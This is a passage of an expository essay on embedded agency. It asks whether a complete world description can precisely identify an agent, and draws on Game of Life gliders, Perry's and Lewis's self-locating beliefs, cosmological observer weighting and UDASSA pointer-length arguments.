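# Can an agent that is part of the universe be described precisely, if "you" are not a precise object?

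## What does it mean to describe an agent precisely?

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about and act on, such as people, animals and robots. Each occupies a small part of the world, is made of the same sort of material as its surroundings, and may have to reason about itself as one more thing in the world. Most of the mathematics of rational choice instead describes a decision-maker who stands outside the world and acts on it through fixed channels. Applying that mathematics to agents inside the world is hard, partly because researchers have no agreed way of saying exactly what such an agent is. The word "you" does not obviously pick out an exact collection of matter, stretch of time or computation, even though everyone uses it without trouble.

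A short argument seems to remove this difficulty. Suppose there is a complete and exact description of the world's laws and state that names nobody as "me". Call this a world description. You are part of the world, so the world description includes an exact description of you.

Paul Christiano's forum post *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011) is about how to assign probabilities to experiences. He writes that if a brain embodying his thoughts exists in some simple universe, then "my thoughts can be described precisely" by describing the universe and then pointing to the network of causes and effects that makes up the thoughts. A commenter asked where that network stops. Recalling an old memory can take a long time, and so can finding a fact in a notebook on your desk. If the memory is part of your mental state, is the notebook part of it too, or the thick reference book on the shelf?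 The commenter could see no principled place to draw the line.

Christiano and the commenter need not contradict each other, because "an exact description of you" can mean three different things. In the weakest sense, it means that the description of the world contains all the facts about the matter you are made of. If it gives the position of every particle in the world, it gives the position of every particle in your body, however anyone decides which particles those are.

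It could also mean that the description identifies you, so that after reading all of it you would know which person in it you are. Nobody in a description of the world is labeled "me", so you may also need a pointer, which is extra information that picks out one part of the described world. The same question comes up in physics. In *I'm still mystified by the Born rule*, Nate Soares asks how, if you knew for certain which quantum state the world is in, you would get from that state to the stream of sensory data you should expect to receive.

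Finally, the conclusion could mean that the description gives a sharp rule for what counts as you. The rule would determine whether each atom near the surface of your skin is part of you, and whether you exist at each moment around the beginning and end of your life.

Identifying a thing and specifying its boundary are separate tasks. A tourist can point at a mountain and make clear which one he means without deciding whether a boulder at its foot is part of it. A lost climber could have a surveyor's rule that assigns every boulder in the range to a peak and still not know which peak she is standing on.

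### An exact world with a glider in it

The Game of Life, which John Conway devised in 1970, is a world that can be described completely. Its space is an unlimited grid of square cells, each either live or dead, and its time advances in steps. At each step, all the cells change at once according to one rule, which depends on a cell's current state and the states of its eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The rule and the starting grid together determine the exact state of every cell at every later time.

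The best-known pattern in this world is the glider, a group of five live cells. Here it is over four steps, with live cells as hash signs and dead cells as dots. Each picture shows the same part of the grid.

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
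. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the left-hand cell of the bottom row die because each has only one live neighbour, and two dead cells come alive because each has exactly three. After four steps, the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell further right. Cells in Life never move, and only one of the five cells that were live at the start is live at step 4.

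Players of the Game of Life normally take a glider to be its five live cells. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Randall Beer (2014) argues that this definition is incomplete. He approaches the glider through a theory of living things as networks of processes that keep producing themselves. On this view the dead cells around the live ones help produce the glider, because the live cells make the right transitions only if all the other cells next to them are dead. Beer therefore counts those dead cells as part of the glider, which gives it 22 cells at step 0.

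The three-by-three block is another exact collection with a fair claim to be the glider. Beer starts with a definition of this kind: a glider is a non-empty three-by-three pattern that recurs every four updates, shifted by one cell horizontally and one vertically. He checked all 512 possible patterns and found 16 that qualify, all rotations or reflections of the shapes at steps 0 and 1 above. He adds that the definition makes sense only against a background of dead cells, since the same nine cells surrounded by live ones would not behave as a glider.

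Conway's rule applies only to cells, so it gives no reason to count the glider as five cells rather than nine or 22, and the choice changes nothing on the grid. Whichever cells we count, the glider travels one cell diagonally every four steps. But the choice can affect when we say the glider ceased to exist. Suppose we switch on the cell in the top right-hand corner of the window at step 0, which touches the live cell in the second row. At the next step there are six live cells, and they don't form a glider. If the glider is its five live cells, it was still there at step 0 and had gone by step 1. But if it is Beer's 22 cells, it had already gone at step 0, because one of the cells that had to be dead was live. People who agree on a complete description of the world can therefore still disagree about when the glider ceased to exist.

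A glider could be defined as all the cells its survival depends on, but that would include cells that hardly anyone would call part of the glider. Beer tried all of the roughly 16.8 million possible settings of the 24 cells immediately around his 22, and found that 99.57 per cent destroy a glider in one of its two basic shapes and 99.87 per cent destroy it in the other. Ten years later, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) worked out the full conditions under which a glider persists, and needed a region of 78 cells to state them. They also found that the cells that matter change from one transition to the next, and that some of them belong to the environment.

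### Exact descriptions and vague words

Computer scientists have a standard measure of how much information an exact description takes. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs the string:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is the string, p ranges over programs, and U is the programming language in which they run. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a program of a few words can print it. A record of a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Of all the strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

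Switching from one programming language to another changes a string's complexity by at most a constant that is the same for every string, because a program written in the first language can run in the second with an interpreter put in front of it. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that this constant may still be large enough to reconcile almost any observed laws of physics with the theory.

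Kolmogorov complexity suits worlds like Conway's Game of Life, where a program that contains the rule, the starting cells and the number of steps can output a vast grid. But it is defined for strings, so someone has to choose the string first. The number of bits needed to describe a glider is undefined until someone decides whether the output should record five cells, nine or 22. Describing Christiano's thoughts likewise requires first deciding what the output should record.

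A word may be vague if such decisions remain open. On philosophers' standard definition, a vague word has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. His height is already known, so measuring him again would not settle the question, and neither would thinking harder about the concept. Sorting men into tall, not tall and borderline would not make the word precise, because it is also unclear where the borderline cases begin. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, attributes the vagueness of "bald" to the way people use the word, since neither the concept nor the practice of speakers specifies an exact number of hairs. Not every philosopher would accept that explanation, and some hold that there is a sharp line but nobody can know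 where it is.

Someone's exact height can thus leave open whether they are tall, and the worry about the opening argument is that an exact world may likewise leave open what counts as you. An obvious response is to stipulate that "glider" means the live cells, or that "you" means everything inside the skin. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns against this kind of response, using the puzzle of whether cutting off one of a creature's two heads counts as decapitating it. Someone who stipulates that "decapitate" means "remove a head" has answered a different question that uses the same word. Whether the warning applies to agents depends on the purpose of the definition. A physicist who treats a planet as a point is also stipulating, and her predictions may be no less accurate as a result.

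### Dualistic and embedded agents

Stipulation is a problem for the theory of agents because the usual definitions put the agent outside the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for his purposes the game is a function that takes in button presses and outputs pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. Because he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging.

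Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence and consists of the same pieces as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant call her "the universe poking itself". She has no controller. Her action is itself a fact about the environment, and since she will take only one, it is unclear what it means to say that she chose it over the others. She is smaller than her environment and cannot store an accurate model of it in full detail. She can also change herself, for better or worse.

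They call an agent like Alexei dualistic, meaning that it exists outside its environment and interacts with it only at set points. They call an agent like Emmy embedded. Their formal example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised reward maximiser, which under some assumptions does reasonably well in every computable environment, although no computer could run it. LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion has taken place, describes embedded agents as made of parts that are not themselves agents, such as bits and atoms. A glider's cells are similar in that they obey the same rule as all the others, and nothing marks them as part of a glider. A glider is hardly an agent, but Life can also contain patterns that carry out any computation a computer can. If one of those patterns reasoned about its own grid, its cells would still obey the same rule, and nothing would mark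 them as part of the pattern.

A theorem about agents needs an exact definition of the agent. In a model like AIXI, the agent is a function that takes a history of observations and rewards and returns an action, and the theorems are about that function. To apply them to Emmy, one has to say which events in her world are her observations, which are her actions, and where she stops and her environment begins (the agent boundary). The design of the game console determines this boundary for Alexei, but somebody has to choose where to draw it for Emmy.

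A rough boundary may be good enough for many purposes, just as the speed of a glider does not depend on how many cells one counts as part of it. Demski and Garrabrant mention a case where the choice of boundary changes what the agent does. Two robots, Emmy Model 1 and Emmy Model 2, run the same source code, have had the same experiences, and face a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Emmy Model 1 wants the action a with the highest payoff f(a). If she counts only her own body as herself, the other robot's action is part of the environment and she holds it fixed. Defecting then gets her 5 instead of 3 if the other robot cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects, so she defects. If she takes herself to be the computation that both bodies are running, the two actions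 are the same action, so f(cooperate) is 3, f(defect) is 1, and she cooperates.

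## Does a complete description of the world say which observer is you?

Suppose each of the two identical Emmys could read a complete description of their world. Each would learn exactly what both robots will do, but she might still not know which one she is. Philosophers have argued for decades about what someone in her position fails to know.

In their best-known example, the philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar along a supermarket floor, pushing his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, and he stopped and rearranged the torn sack in his cart. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he had not believed "I am making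 a mess" until then.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains why no other wording seems to account for what he did. Perry might have believed that the bearded man in the blue shirt was making a mess without realising that he was that man. If he had forgotten his own name, he could have believed that John Perry was making a mess and kept looking for John Perry. All the other customers could have believed both things without touching the sugar in their own carts. Perry seems to need the word "I" to express his discovery. "I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when.

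The word "now" raises the same problem. Perry describes a professor who knows all day that a meeting starts at noon. He sits motionless in his office until noon, then suddenly gets up because he has come to believe that the meeting starts now. A description of the world lists what happens at noon and at every other time, but it doesn't mark any of those times as the present.

Perry also lacked some ordinary information, and the shop's security footage might have corrected his mistake. In 1979 David Lewis described a case in which no such information is missing. Two gods live in the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of their world equally well, so neither can work out his own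 location from what he sees. A god who discovered that he lived on the tallest mountain would learn something, even though he already knew every fact about the world.

### Two agents in a symmetrical world

We might not trust our intuitions about all-knowing gods, because such gods are so strange. The Game of Life provides a similar case that anyone can check. Here is a grid with a mirror line down the middle, followed by the same grid one step later.

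```
step 0                   step 1
. . # . . | . . # . .    . . . . . | . . . . .
. # . . . | . . . # .    . # . # . | . # . # .
. # # # . | . # # # .    . # # . . | . . # # .
. . . . . | . . . . .    . . # . . | . . # . .
```

The right half is the mirror image of the left at both steps, and it will be at every later step. Two cells are neighbours exactly when their mirror images are, so in a symmetrical grid a cell and its mirror image have the same number of live neighbours. They also have the same state, and Conway's rule depends only on these two things, so the next grid is symmetrical too.

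Gliders can't reason about where they are, so we replace each one with a pattern large enough to run a program that can. We make the eastern agent the exact mirror image of the western one and assume that both know the complete description of the world.

Any description that fits one agent and uses only the terms of Conway's rule (live, dead, neighbour and step) also fits the other. The grid is symmetrical, so if a statement in these terms is true of the western agent, replacing every cell involved with its mirror image gives a true statement about the eastern agent. For example, if the western agent is 80 cells away from another agent, so is the eastern agent. If a certain part of the western agent's memory will be empty after 900 steps, the matching part of the eastern agent's memory will be too.

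Someone outside the grid could number the columns, putting the western agent at column −40 and the eastern one at column 40. A sentence could then be true of only one agent, just as only one of Lewis's gods throws manna. But each agent would still have to find out which column it was in, and whatever one did, the other would do in mirror image. If the western agent concluded "I am at column 40", so would the eastern agent, and one of them would be wrong. A cleverer program would not help, because Life has no chance events that could make the two behave differently.

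The pointer they need is a single bit, east or west. Adding it to the world description wouldn't help, because both agents would read the same bit. For the bit to help, one agent would have to receive "east" and the other "west", and the grid would then no longer be symmetrical.

Suppose we break the symmetry by putting a block (a square of four live cells, which never changes) beside the eastern agent only. An agent that detects a block next to it can now find "the agent next to the block" in the world description and work out where it is. People can usually locate themselves the same way, because each of us knows some description that fits nobody else. But the agent also needs the premise that it is next to the block, and the world description doesn't supply that. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds some merit in this reply but notes that it relies on the theory in dispute. That is why philosophers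 use examples with symmetrical worlds and all-knowing gods, where no such identifying description is available.

### What the gods don't know

A belief is usually represented as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Lewis concluded that this is too coarse and replaced possible worlds with centred worlds, each of which is a possible world with a marked individual and time. "There is a block in the east" rules out whole worlds, while "I am in the east" can rule out one individual in a world and leave another. The Life agents have narrowed the possible worlds down to one, w. At step t, two centred worlds remain, ⟨w, t, west⟩ and ⟨w, t, east⟩, and no further fact about w can eliminate either.

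Perry instead distinguished what someone believes from the state of mind in which they believe it. One of his examples is Heimson, a man who thinks he is David Hume. When Heimson thinks "I wrote the *Treatise*", he is in the same state of mind as Hume was when he thought those words, but Hume's belief was true and Heimson's is false. Two Life agents that both conclude "I am at column 40" are like Hume and Heimson. On this account, the shopper in the supermarket may not have learned any new fact. He could already have believed that John Perry was making a mess, and then come to believe it in the "I" way, which made him look in his own cart.

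Neither account explains why a creature would have such beliefs. Ismael (2011), in *Précis of The Situated Self*, starts from their use in getting around. A creature that steers by an internal model of the world is like someone with a map, who needs a red dot marking her own position as well as the streets. As she walks, the streets stay fixed and the dot has to move. The creature therefore treats its own situation as a free parameter and keeps resetting it from what it senses. Ismael takes "I" to be the standpoint from which the creature does this, and she denies that it names a soul or some other inner object that science has overlooked. If she is right, a description of the world could include the whole creature, even the mechanism that moves the dot, and leave nothing out, but it still couldn't put the dot in the right place for someone reading it.

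Other philosophers think that Perry and Lewis rediscovered Gottlob Frege's older puzzle about how someone can believe something of a person under one name but not under another. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever retell the supermarket story using Superman. The shopper is looking for Clark Kent, who is making a mess, and keeps walking past Superman. When he realises that Superman is Clark Kent, he stops searching and tells Superman to clean up. His beliefs and behaviour change much as Perry's did, but his discovery is not about himself. Ofra Magidor's "The Myth of the De Se" (2015), which takes "de se" from Lewis's term for beliefs about oneself, also treats Perry's and Lewis's cases as ordinary Frege puzzles. On this view, whatever solves Frege's puzzle will also solve the puzzle about Perry's shopper.

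The Stanford Encyclopedia grants that this might defeat Lewis's claim that we need a new kind of thing to believe. But it argues that self-locating beliefs could still be a distinct kind of belief. Suppose we always think of people under some guise, such as "the shopper with the torn sack" or "that man over there". Perry could have thought of himself under both of those guises and kept walking, so the guise he acquired at the end must be different. That guise need not involve the word "I". Ruth Millikan imagined creatures who each have a private name that they use only to think of themselves as themselves. These creatures would have self-locating beliefs without indexicals.

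The symmetrical grid also shows a difference between the two supermarket stories. "Superman is Clark Kent" could appear in a description of the world, and any shopper who read it would lose that confusion. The Life agents already have every such sentence, and it hasn't helped them. So even if Cappelen, Dever and Magidor are right that we need no new theory of belief, a complete description of the world can leave its readers ignorant of who they are.

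### Which copy are we?

Cosmologists meet the same problem when they try to test their theories. Many of their models predict a universe much larger than the part we can observe, and possibly infinite. In a large enough universe, everything humanity has ever recorded or remembered almost certainly exists in more than one place. Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, ask how anyone could make predictions in such a universe. A theory might predict exactly what each copy of humanity will see next. But if the copies will see different things, the theory makes no definite prediction about what we will see, because it does not specify which copy is us. Srednicki and Hartle (2010), in *The Xerographic Distribution*, point out that this would be true even of a complete theory without quantum mechanics or chance.

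They therefore add a second assumption to the theory, which is a probability ξ(A) that we are copy A. They call these probabilities the xerographic distribution, after the process used in photocopiers. If there are N copies, the probability that we will see some result q is

P(we see q) = ξ(1) × P(q at 1) + ξ(2) × P(q at 2) + … + ξ(N) × P(q at N)

where P(q at A) is the theory's probability that copy A will see q.

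We can get an example with two observers by returning to the symmetrical grid without the block and adding one glider, far away and on course to hit the eastern agent. No influence in Life spreads faster than one cell per step, so the two agents will still have the same data for a long time. The theory here is Conway's rule plus the starting grid, and it predicts with certainty that the glider will hit the eastern agent and miss the western one. The probability that "we" will be hit is therefore ξ(east) × 1 + ξ(west) × 0, which equals ξ(east). This is 0.5 with equal weights and 0.9 if we set ξ(east) to 0.9, although the theory is the same in both cases.

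Srednicki and Hartle think scientists should test equal weights, the obvious choice, like any other assumption. They illustrate this with Boltzmann brains, which form out of random fluctuations, complete with false memories. Suppose a theory predicts one ordinary civilisation with our data and a vast number of Boltzmann brains that also have it. If we give every copy the same weight, we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains and should expect the next few seconds to look nothing like the past. When the world is still orderly a few seconds later, that counts heavily against the combination of this theory and equal weights. The same theory with all the weight on the ordinary civilisation predicts an orderly future, which is what we observe.

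The weights can also decide which theory the evidence favours. In a model that Srednicki and Hartle use, the universe goes through a series of cycles, each red or blue. Suppose there are 100 cycles, each with an even chance of containing an observer. Under one theory all the cycles are red, under the other only ten are, and we observe red. If our evidence is only that some observer sees red, it barely distinguishes the theories, because its probability is almost exactly 1 under the first and 0.999 under the second. If we are instead equally likely to be any of the observers, whether in a red or a blue cycle, our observation is ten times as probable under the first theory.

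Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, had already warned against reasoning as if some process had picked us at random, which they called the selection fallacy. They imagined a theory on which intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere far outnumber humans, and argued that it would be absurd to reject the theory merely because it makes humans untypical. Hartle and Hertog (2015), in *The Observer Strikes Back*, say that predicting our observations requires stating exactly what we mean by "us". A distribution over copies is one part of such a statement, but it also assumes a definite number of copies to weight, even if the edges of each are as unclear as a glider's.

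Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, agree that a cosmological theory "says nothing whatever about who I am", but they don't think this leaves scientists free to choose the weights. In a large enough universe, some observers will measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 5 degrees, while we measure about 2.7. If we put all the weight on those observers, we could make almost any theory predict 5 degrees. Azhar and colleagues therefore propose that an observer should reason as if she had been picked at random, with equal chances, from all the observers in the theory's possible universes who share her "subjective state", meaning everything she believes at that instant about herself and her surroundings. This also resolves the case about Jupiter, because humans know they don't live there.

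In their worked example, a theory allows two universes, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The first contains one observer in your subjective state, who will have a heart attack within a day. The second contains two, one of whom will have a heart attack. Three typical runs would produce the first universe once and the second twice, giving five observers in your state, three of whom have heart attacks. If you are a typical one of the five, your chance of a heart attack is 60 per cent. Hartle and Hertog's method also treats you as a typical observer but, as Azhar and colleagues describe it, weights a universe by its probability alone, however many observers it contains. It would give 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2, or about 67 per cent.

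### Is there a right answer about the odds?

Azhar and colleagues defend equal weights with an example from the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin, in which everyone at a conference has to bet on the colour of their own hat, which they cannot see. Everyone can see that about 80 per cent of the hats in the room are white. If they all assume that they are typical and bet on white, about 80 per cent win, whereas only half would win on average by betting at random. Azhar and colleagues argue that their principle likewise maximises the expected share of observers who draw correct conclusions.

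Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, asks why an observer should aim at that. She first distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about where or when one is. Someone who wakes without an alarm may not know the time, but they wake at only one time on any given morning, so the times they consider belong to different possible worlds. Adlam calls this superficial self-locating uncertainty. A biological process determines when people wake, and what we know about that process can guide the probabilities we assign to those times.

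In the pure kind, all the possibilities belong to the same world. Her example, from the philosopher Adam Elga, is a man who believes he is Dr Evil and then learns that somebody has made a duplicate of Dr Evil with exactly the same experiences. There are facts about how each man came to exist, but no process assigned "him" to one body rather than the other. An outsider can't give him odds on being Dr Evil, because the outsider is already certain which man is Dr Evil and which is the duplicate. The two Life agents are in the same position.

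A small change can turn pure uncertainty into superficial uncertainty. Suppose two copies of a woman wake up, one with blue hair and one with green, and neither has seen her hair. If the dyes feel the same, their uncertainty about their hair color is pure. If exactly one dye makes the eyes sting, the uncertainty is superficial, because the copy with sore eyes can work out her hair color by learning which dye stings, which is an ordinary fact about the world.

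Adlam argues that in pure cases nothing about rationality determines the odds, except perhaps that they must be consistent. Suppose that five copies of you sleep for a year and receive food in proportion to the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. On waking, and before learning anything about their size, all five must make the same bet about which number they had. If they want the largest total winnings, they should bet on 1, because two of them will win. But if they think a copy's winnings matter in proportion to its body mass, and the copy with the number 10 is by far the heaviest, they should bet on 10. In general, if c(i) is how much the winnings of copy i matter to them, they should bet as though the probability of being copy i were

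p(i) = c(i) / (c(1) + c(2) + … + c(N))

No experiment could correct these odds, because they only restate what the copies care about. Most Boltzmann brains vanish before they could spend any winnings, so it would be reasonable not to care whether they win, and to bet as if you were certain you weren't one.

Adlam argues that aiming at true beliefs instead of money does not avoid the difficulty, because one still has to decide whose beliefs count. She also does not accept equal odds as a basic principle of reason. The same possibilities can often be divided up in more than one way, and giving each part equal odds then produces different answers, a problem known as Bertrand's paradox.

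A thought experiment in Azhar and colleagues' paper challenges her view. Five clones wake in identical rooms, numbered in the order the clones were made, and a fair random draw then gives each clone a second number from 1 to 5. No clone knows either of its numbers. A correct guess wins $10 and a wrong one loses $1. If the whole procedure is repeated on every clone 100 times, 99.77 per cent of the final clones will come out ahead, whether they bet on the room numbers or the drawn ones. Azhar and colleagues know of no sensible account of a physical difference between the two bets.

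Adlam's distinction suggests one. The draw gives every clone a one-in-five chance of each number, so the odds on the drawn number are one in five however much weight you give to each clone. The odds on the room number depend entirely on those weights. A clone who cared only about whoever was in room 5 would always bet on room 5, but he would have no reason to favour 5 in the draw. That would be a peculiar thing to care about, but showing him how many clones lose by betting his way would not persuade him unless he already cared about the others.

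## How much information does it take to pick an observer out of the world?

Some writers have tried to derive the odds on which observer you are from the length of the pointer that picks out each one. A pointer is information, so its length can be measured in bits, and some observers may need longer pointers than others. On this proposal, observers with shorter pointers get more weight. To judge it, we need to know how long pointers are. Surprisingly, it can take far more information to pick out one part of a world than to describe the whole world.

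### Why a part can cost more than the whole

A short program can print every string of three bits in order:

```
000  001  010  011  100  101  110  111
```

If we change one number in the program, it will print every string of a million bits instead, and writing that number takes only about 20 bits. Yet nearly all the strings on this longer list have a complexity of about a million bits. The list is simple because it includes every string of that length, so the program doesn't need to specify any particular one. Picking out one string takes as many bits as the program saved, because the string's position on the list, written in binary, is the string itself. On the short list, for example, 101 is number 5, counting from zero, and 5 in binary is 101.

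One way to describe any part of a world is to describe the world and then add a pointer, so

K(part) ≤ K(world) + length(pointer) + c

where c is the length of the instructions for running the world and reading off the part. A part can cost much more than its world, but apart from c it never costs more than the world and the pointer together.

Pointers are more useful in a world that leaves most possible things out. For example, a Game of Life grid might be 2^20 cells on each side and run for 2^20 steps (2^20 is about a million). Picking out one cell at one step takes 20 bits each for the row, column and step, or 60 bits in total. If an agent in this world fills a square 2^15 cells on each side, writing out its state takes over a billion bits, one for each cell. A pointer to the agent needs only 60 bits for the step and the square's top left-hand corner, plus at most 20 for its width. If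 Conway's rule and the starting grid fit into a program of 10,000 bits, the program and pointer together give the agent's exact state in about 10,080 bits.

This works only if the starting grid is simple. If each cell were set by a coin toss, the grid would almost certainly take about 2^40 bits to describe, roughly a thousand times as many as the agent. Describing the agent directly would then take fewer bits than describing the world and picking the agent out of it.

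Copies also reduce the information needed to pick out an agent. If we toss a coin 60 times and read the result as an address, the chance of hitting one particular cell at one particular step is 2^−60. But if the same agent appears at 1,024 places in the history of the grid, the chance of hitting the corner of one of them is 1,024 × 2^−60, or 2^−50. This is the same as the chance of guessing 50 tosses correctly, so picking out the agent effectively takes 50 bits, although every address is still 60 bits long. In general, N identical targets reduce the information needed by log₂ N bits.

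### Observer-moments and the universal distribution

In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Christiano applies this approach to his own thoughts. He assumes that having an experience is a matter of a certain computation, and suggests that the probability of an experience falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to specify that computation. If a description of the universe takes u bits and a pointer to his thoughts within it takes v, his thoughts get a weight of at least 2^−(u+v). He expects this two-part description to be the shortest way to specify them, because a direct description of his brain and its boundary with the world would be "spectacularly complex".

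People who use simplicity to choose between theories of the universe usually count the observers in each universe in a separate step. Christiano instead uses a single step, applying the measure of simplicity directly to experiences.

He later added a note saying that Wei Dai had already proposed exactly this. Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, a message to a mailing list, considered several ways of assigning probabilities to what he called observer-instants. In the first, each observer-instant is a finite string of bits, and its probability is proportional to its weight under the universal distribution. To get that weight, imagine feeding a computer a program whose bits come from tosses of a fair coin. The weight of a string x is the chance that the computer outputs x:

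m(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p) over every program p for which U(p) = x

Short programs contribute most, so m(x) is roughly 2^−K(x). Copies count because each one adds more programs to the sum.

Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* explains that the name is short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The assumption is that you should think of your present observer-moment as randomly selected from all observer-moments, and the universal distribution gives the probability of each. Finney defines an observer-moment as a piece of conscious experience too short to contain any perceptible change. He strongly suspects that observers like us get most of their weight from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer. Dai has since given up UDASSA in favour of updateless decision theory, in which an agent looks for the best policy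 without first working out which observer it is.

### World and claw

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the two parts of such a program the "world" and the "claw". The world might be a valley in which Bob sees red and Sally sees blue. The claw, like the grabber in an arcade machine, picks out either what Bob sees or what Sally sees.

Carlsmith points out that this picture needs two assumptions. The shortest program for your observations has to work by simulating a world and extracting you from it. The world and the claw also have to occupy separate stretches of the program, so that we can hold the world fixed and compare the lengths of different claws. He finds the separation harder to believe, because a program might use the same bits twice. In the Life world, a claw could contain the instruction "go to the address given by the first 60 bits of the world program". This instruction takes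 only a few bits, however large the grid is. An agent that happened to live at that address would be far more probable than its identical copies elsewhere.

Identical observers get unequal weights even without this trick. Carlsmith imagines a million identical men in rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, with a claw that finds a man by his room number in binary. Room 1 needs one digit and room 10 needs four (1010). On the machine he describes, each extra digit divides the weight by three, so you are 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10.

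He finds this hard to believe because of what it implies about bets. Suppose you wake in either room 1 or room 2, and an identical man wakes in the other. Room 2 takes one more binary digit to write (10 rather than 1), so on this view you should be 75 per cent confident that you are in room 1. You should then accept a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2, because your expected gain is 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5. The other man reasons in the same way, and together you lose $40 every time. Someone with Adlam's view of self-location could answer that the bet is fine for anyone who cares three times as much about the man in room 1, but it is hard to see why the length of a binary number should make anyone care more.

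Unequal weights do have advantages. You can't give infinitely many copies equal positive probabilities, because their sum would exceed one, but weights that shrink fast enough have a finite sum. Unequal weights might also explain why we should expect not to be Boltzmann brains. Carlsmith compares the problem to a copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal in the middle of the Library of Babel, Borges's imaginary library of all possible books. Other copies are on the shelves, but "the book on the pedestal" is a much shorter pointer than any shelf number. If ordinary observers likewise have much shorter pointers than Boltzmann brains, we can expect to be ordinary observers. Nobody has shown what would make their pointers shorter. One of Christiano's commenters asked whether a person near an easily described landmark, such as a giant black hole, would have a shorter pointer. Christiano accepted that the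 theory has consequences like this, but thought most landmarks would take too many bits to describe to make much difference.

A variant of the theory proposed in a forum post puts all the information in the claw. The world is always the same short program, which runs every possible program a little at a time. It runs one step of the first, then another step of the first and one of the second, and so on. Every computable universe appears somewhere in its output, so the claw has to specify both which universe you live in and where you are in it. The world is then about as simple as the list of all strings, and the claw is correspondingly longer. This variant also shows that information about which world you are in can be moved from the world to the claw without changing the theory's purpose.

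The same post discusses what the claw should output. Suppose someone says "I'm from…" and you try to guess the next word. You expect "California" more than "Nuuk", because far more people come from California. But a measure based only on the word would probably favour "Nuuk", because it is a shorter string. The output therefore has to be your observation in its setting, and someone has to specify how much of the setting to include.

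### Is the pointer really the shortest way?

A commenter on Christiano's post thought the theory defeated itself. The observer's state can be worked out from a world and a pointer, so it can't be more complex than the two together, and the commenter asked whether we should then believe that only the state exists. The inequality is correct, and is the one given above for a part and its world. But Christiano was asking for the shortest program that outputs the state, and he thinks this program happens to run a universe first. He was happy to call his approach solipsism, but considered it an empty sort because other people's states probably have equally short programs.

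The commenter then questioned whether the shortest program runs a universe at all. If every possible outcome of every quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, a pointer to you must also pick out your branch. Reality might then resemble the Library of Babel, where giving a book's location takes as many bits as copying it out. Another commenter replied, correctly, that a program can be short even if it takes an enormous time to run, but this doesn't shorten the pointer.

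Counting copies gives Christiano a better reply. Suppose a thousand quantum events in a distant galaxy have two possible outcomes each and don't affect your thoughts. Naming your exact branch takes a thousand extra bits. But 2^1000 branches contain your thoughts, and having that many copies saves a thousand bits, so the effective length of the description is unchanged. Only events that affect your thoughts add to it. If you remember a coin toss, the pointer needs a bit for it, but so does a direct description of your memory. This makes the comparison closer than the library example suggests, though it doesn't prove that picking you out of the universe takes fewer bits than describing you directly.

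There may also be a program shorter than either. The commenter asked whether Socrates's thoughts, or even a cow's, could really contain the whole of modern physics in hidden form. A much smaller and cruder world, with no galaxies or atoms, might produce the cow's thoughts from a shorter program. If so, under UDASSA, the cow should expect to live in the cruder world.

Others worried that the theory makes simple experiences too likely. "Ten heads in a row" seems simpler than "HTTHTHHHTH", so perhaps we should see ten heads more often than once in 1,024 attempts. One commenter was confident, from tossing coins, that we don't. Christiano conceded that the probability might be slightly higher, but said that the same is true of ordinary prediction with the universal distribution. A program that saves a few bits by assuming that certain tosses all come up heads must also specify which tosses, and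 this can easily use up the bits it saved.

### Which language?

All these lengths depend on a choice of programming language. The invariance theorem, which we met earlier without its name, puts a fixed limit c on how much switching from language U to language V can change the complexity of any string x:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

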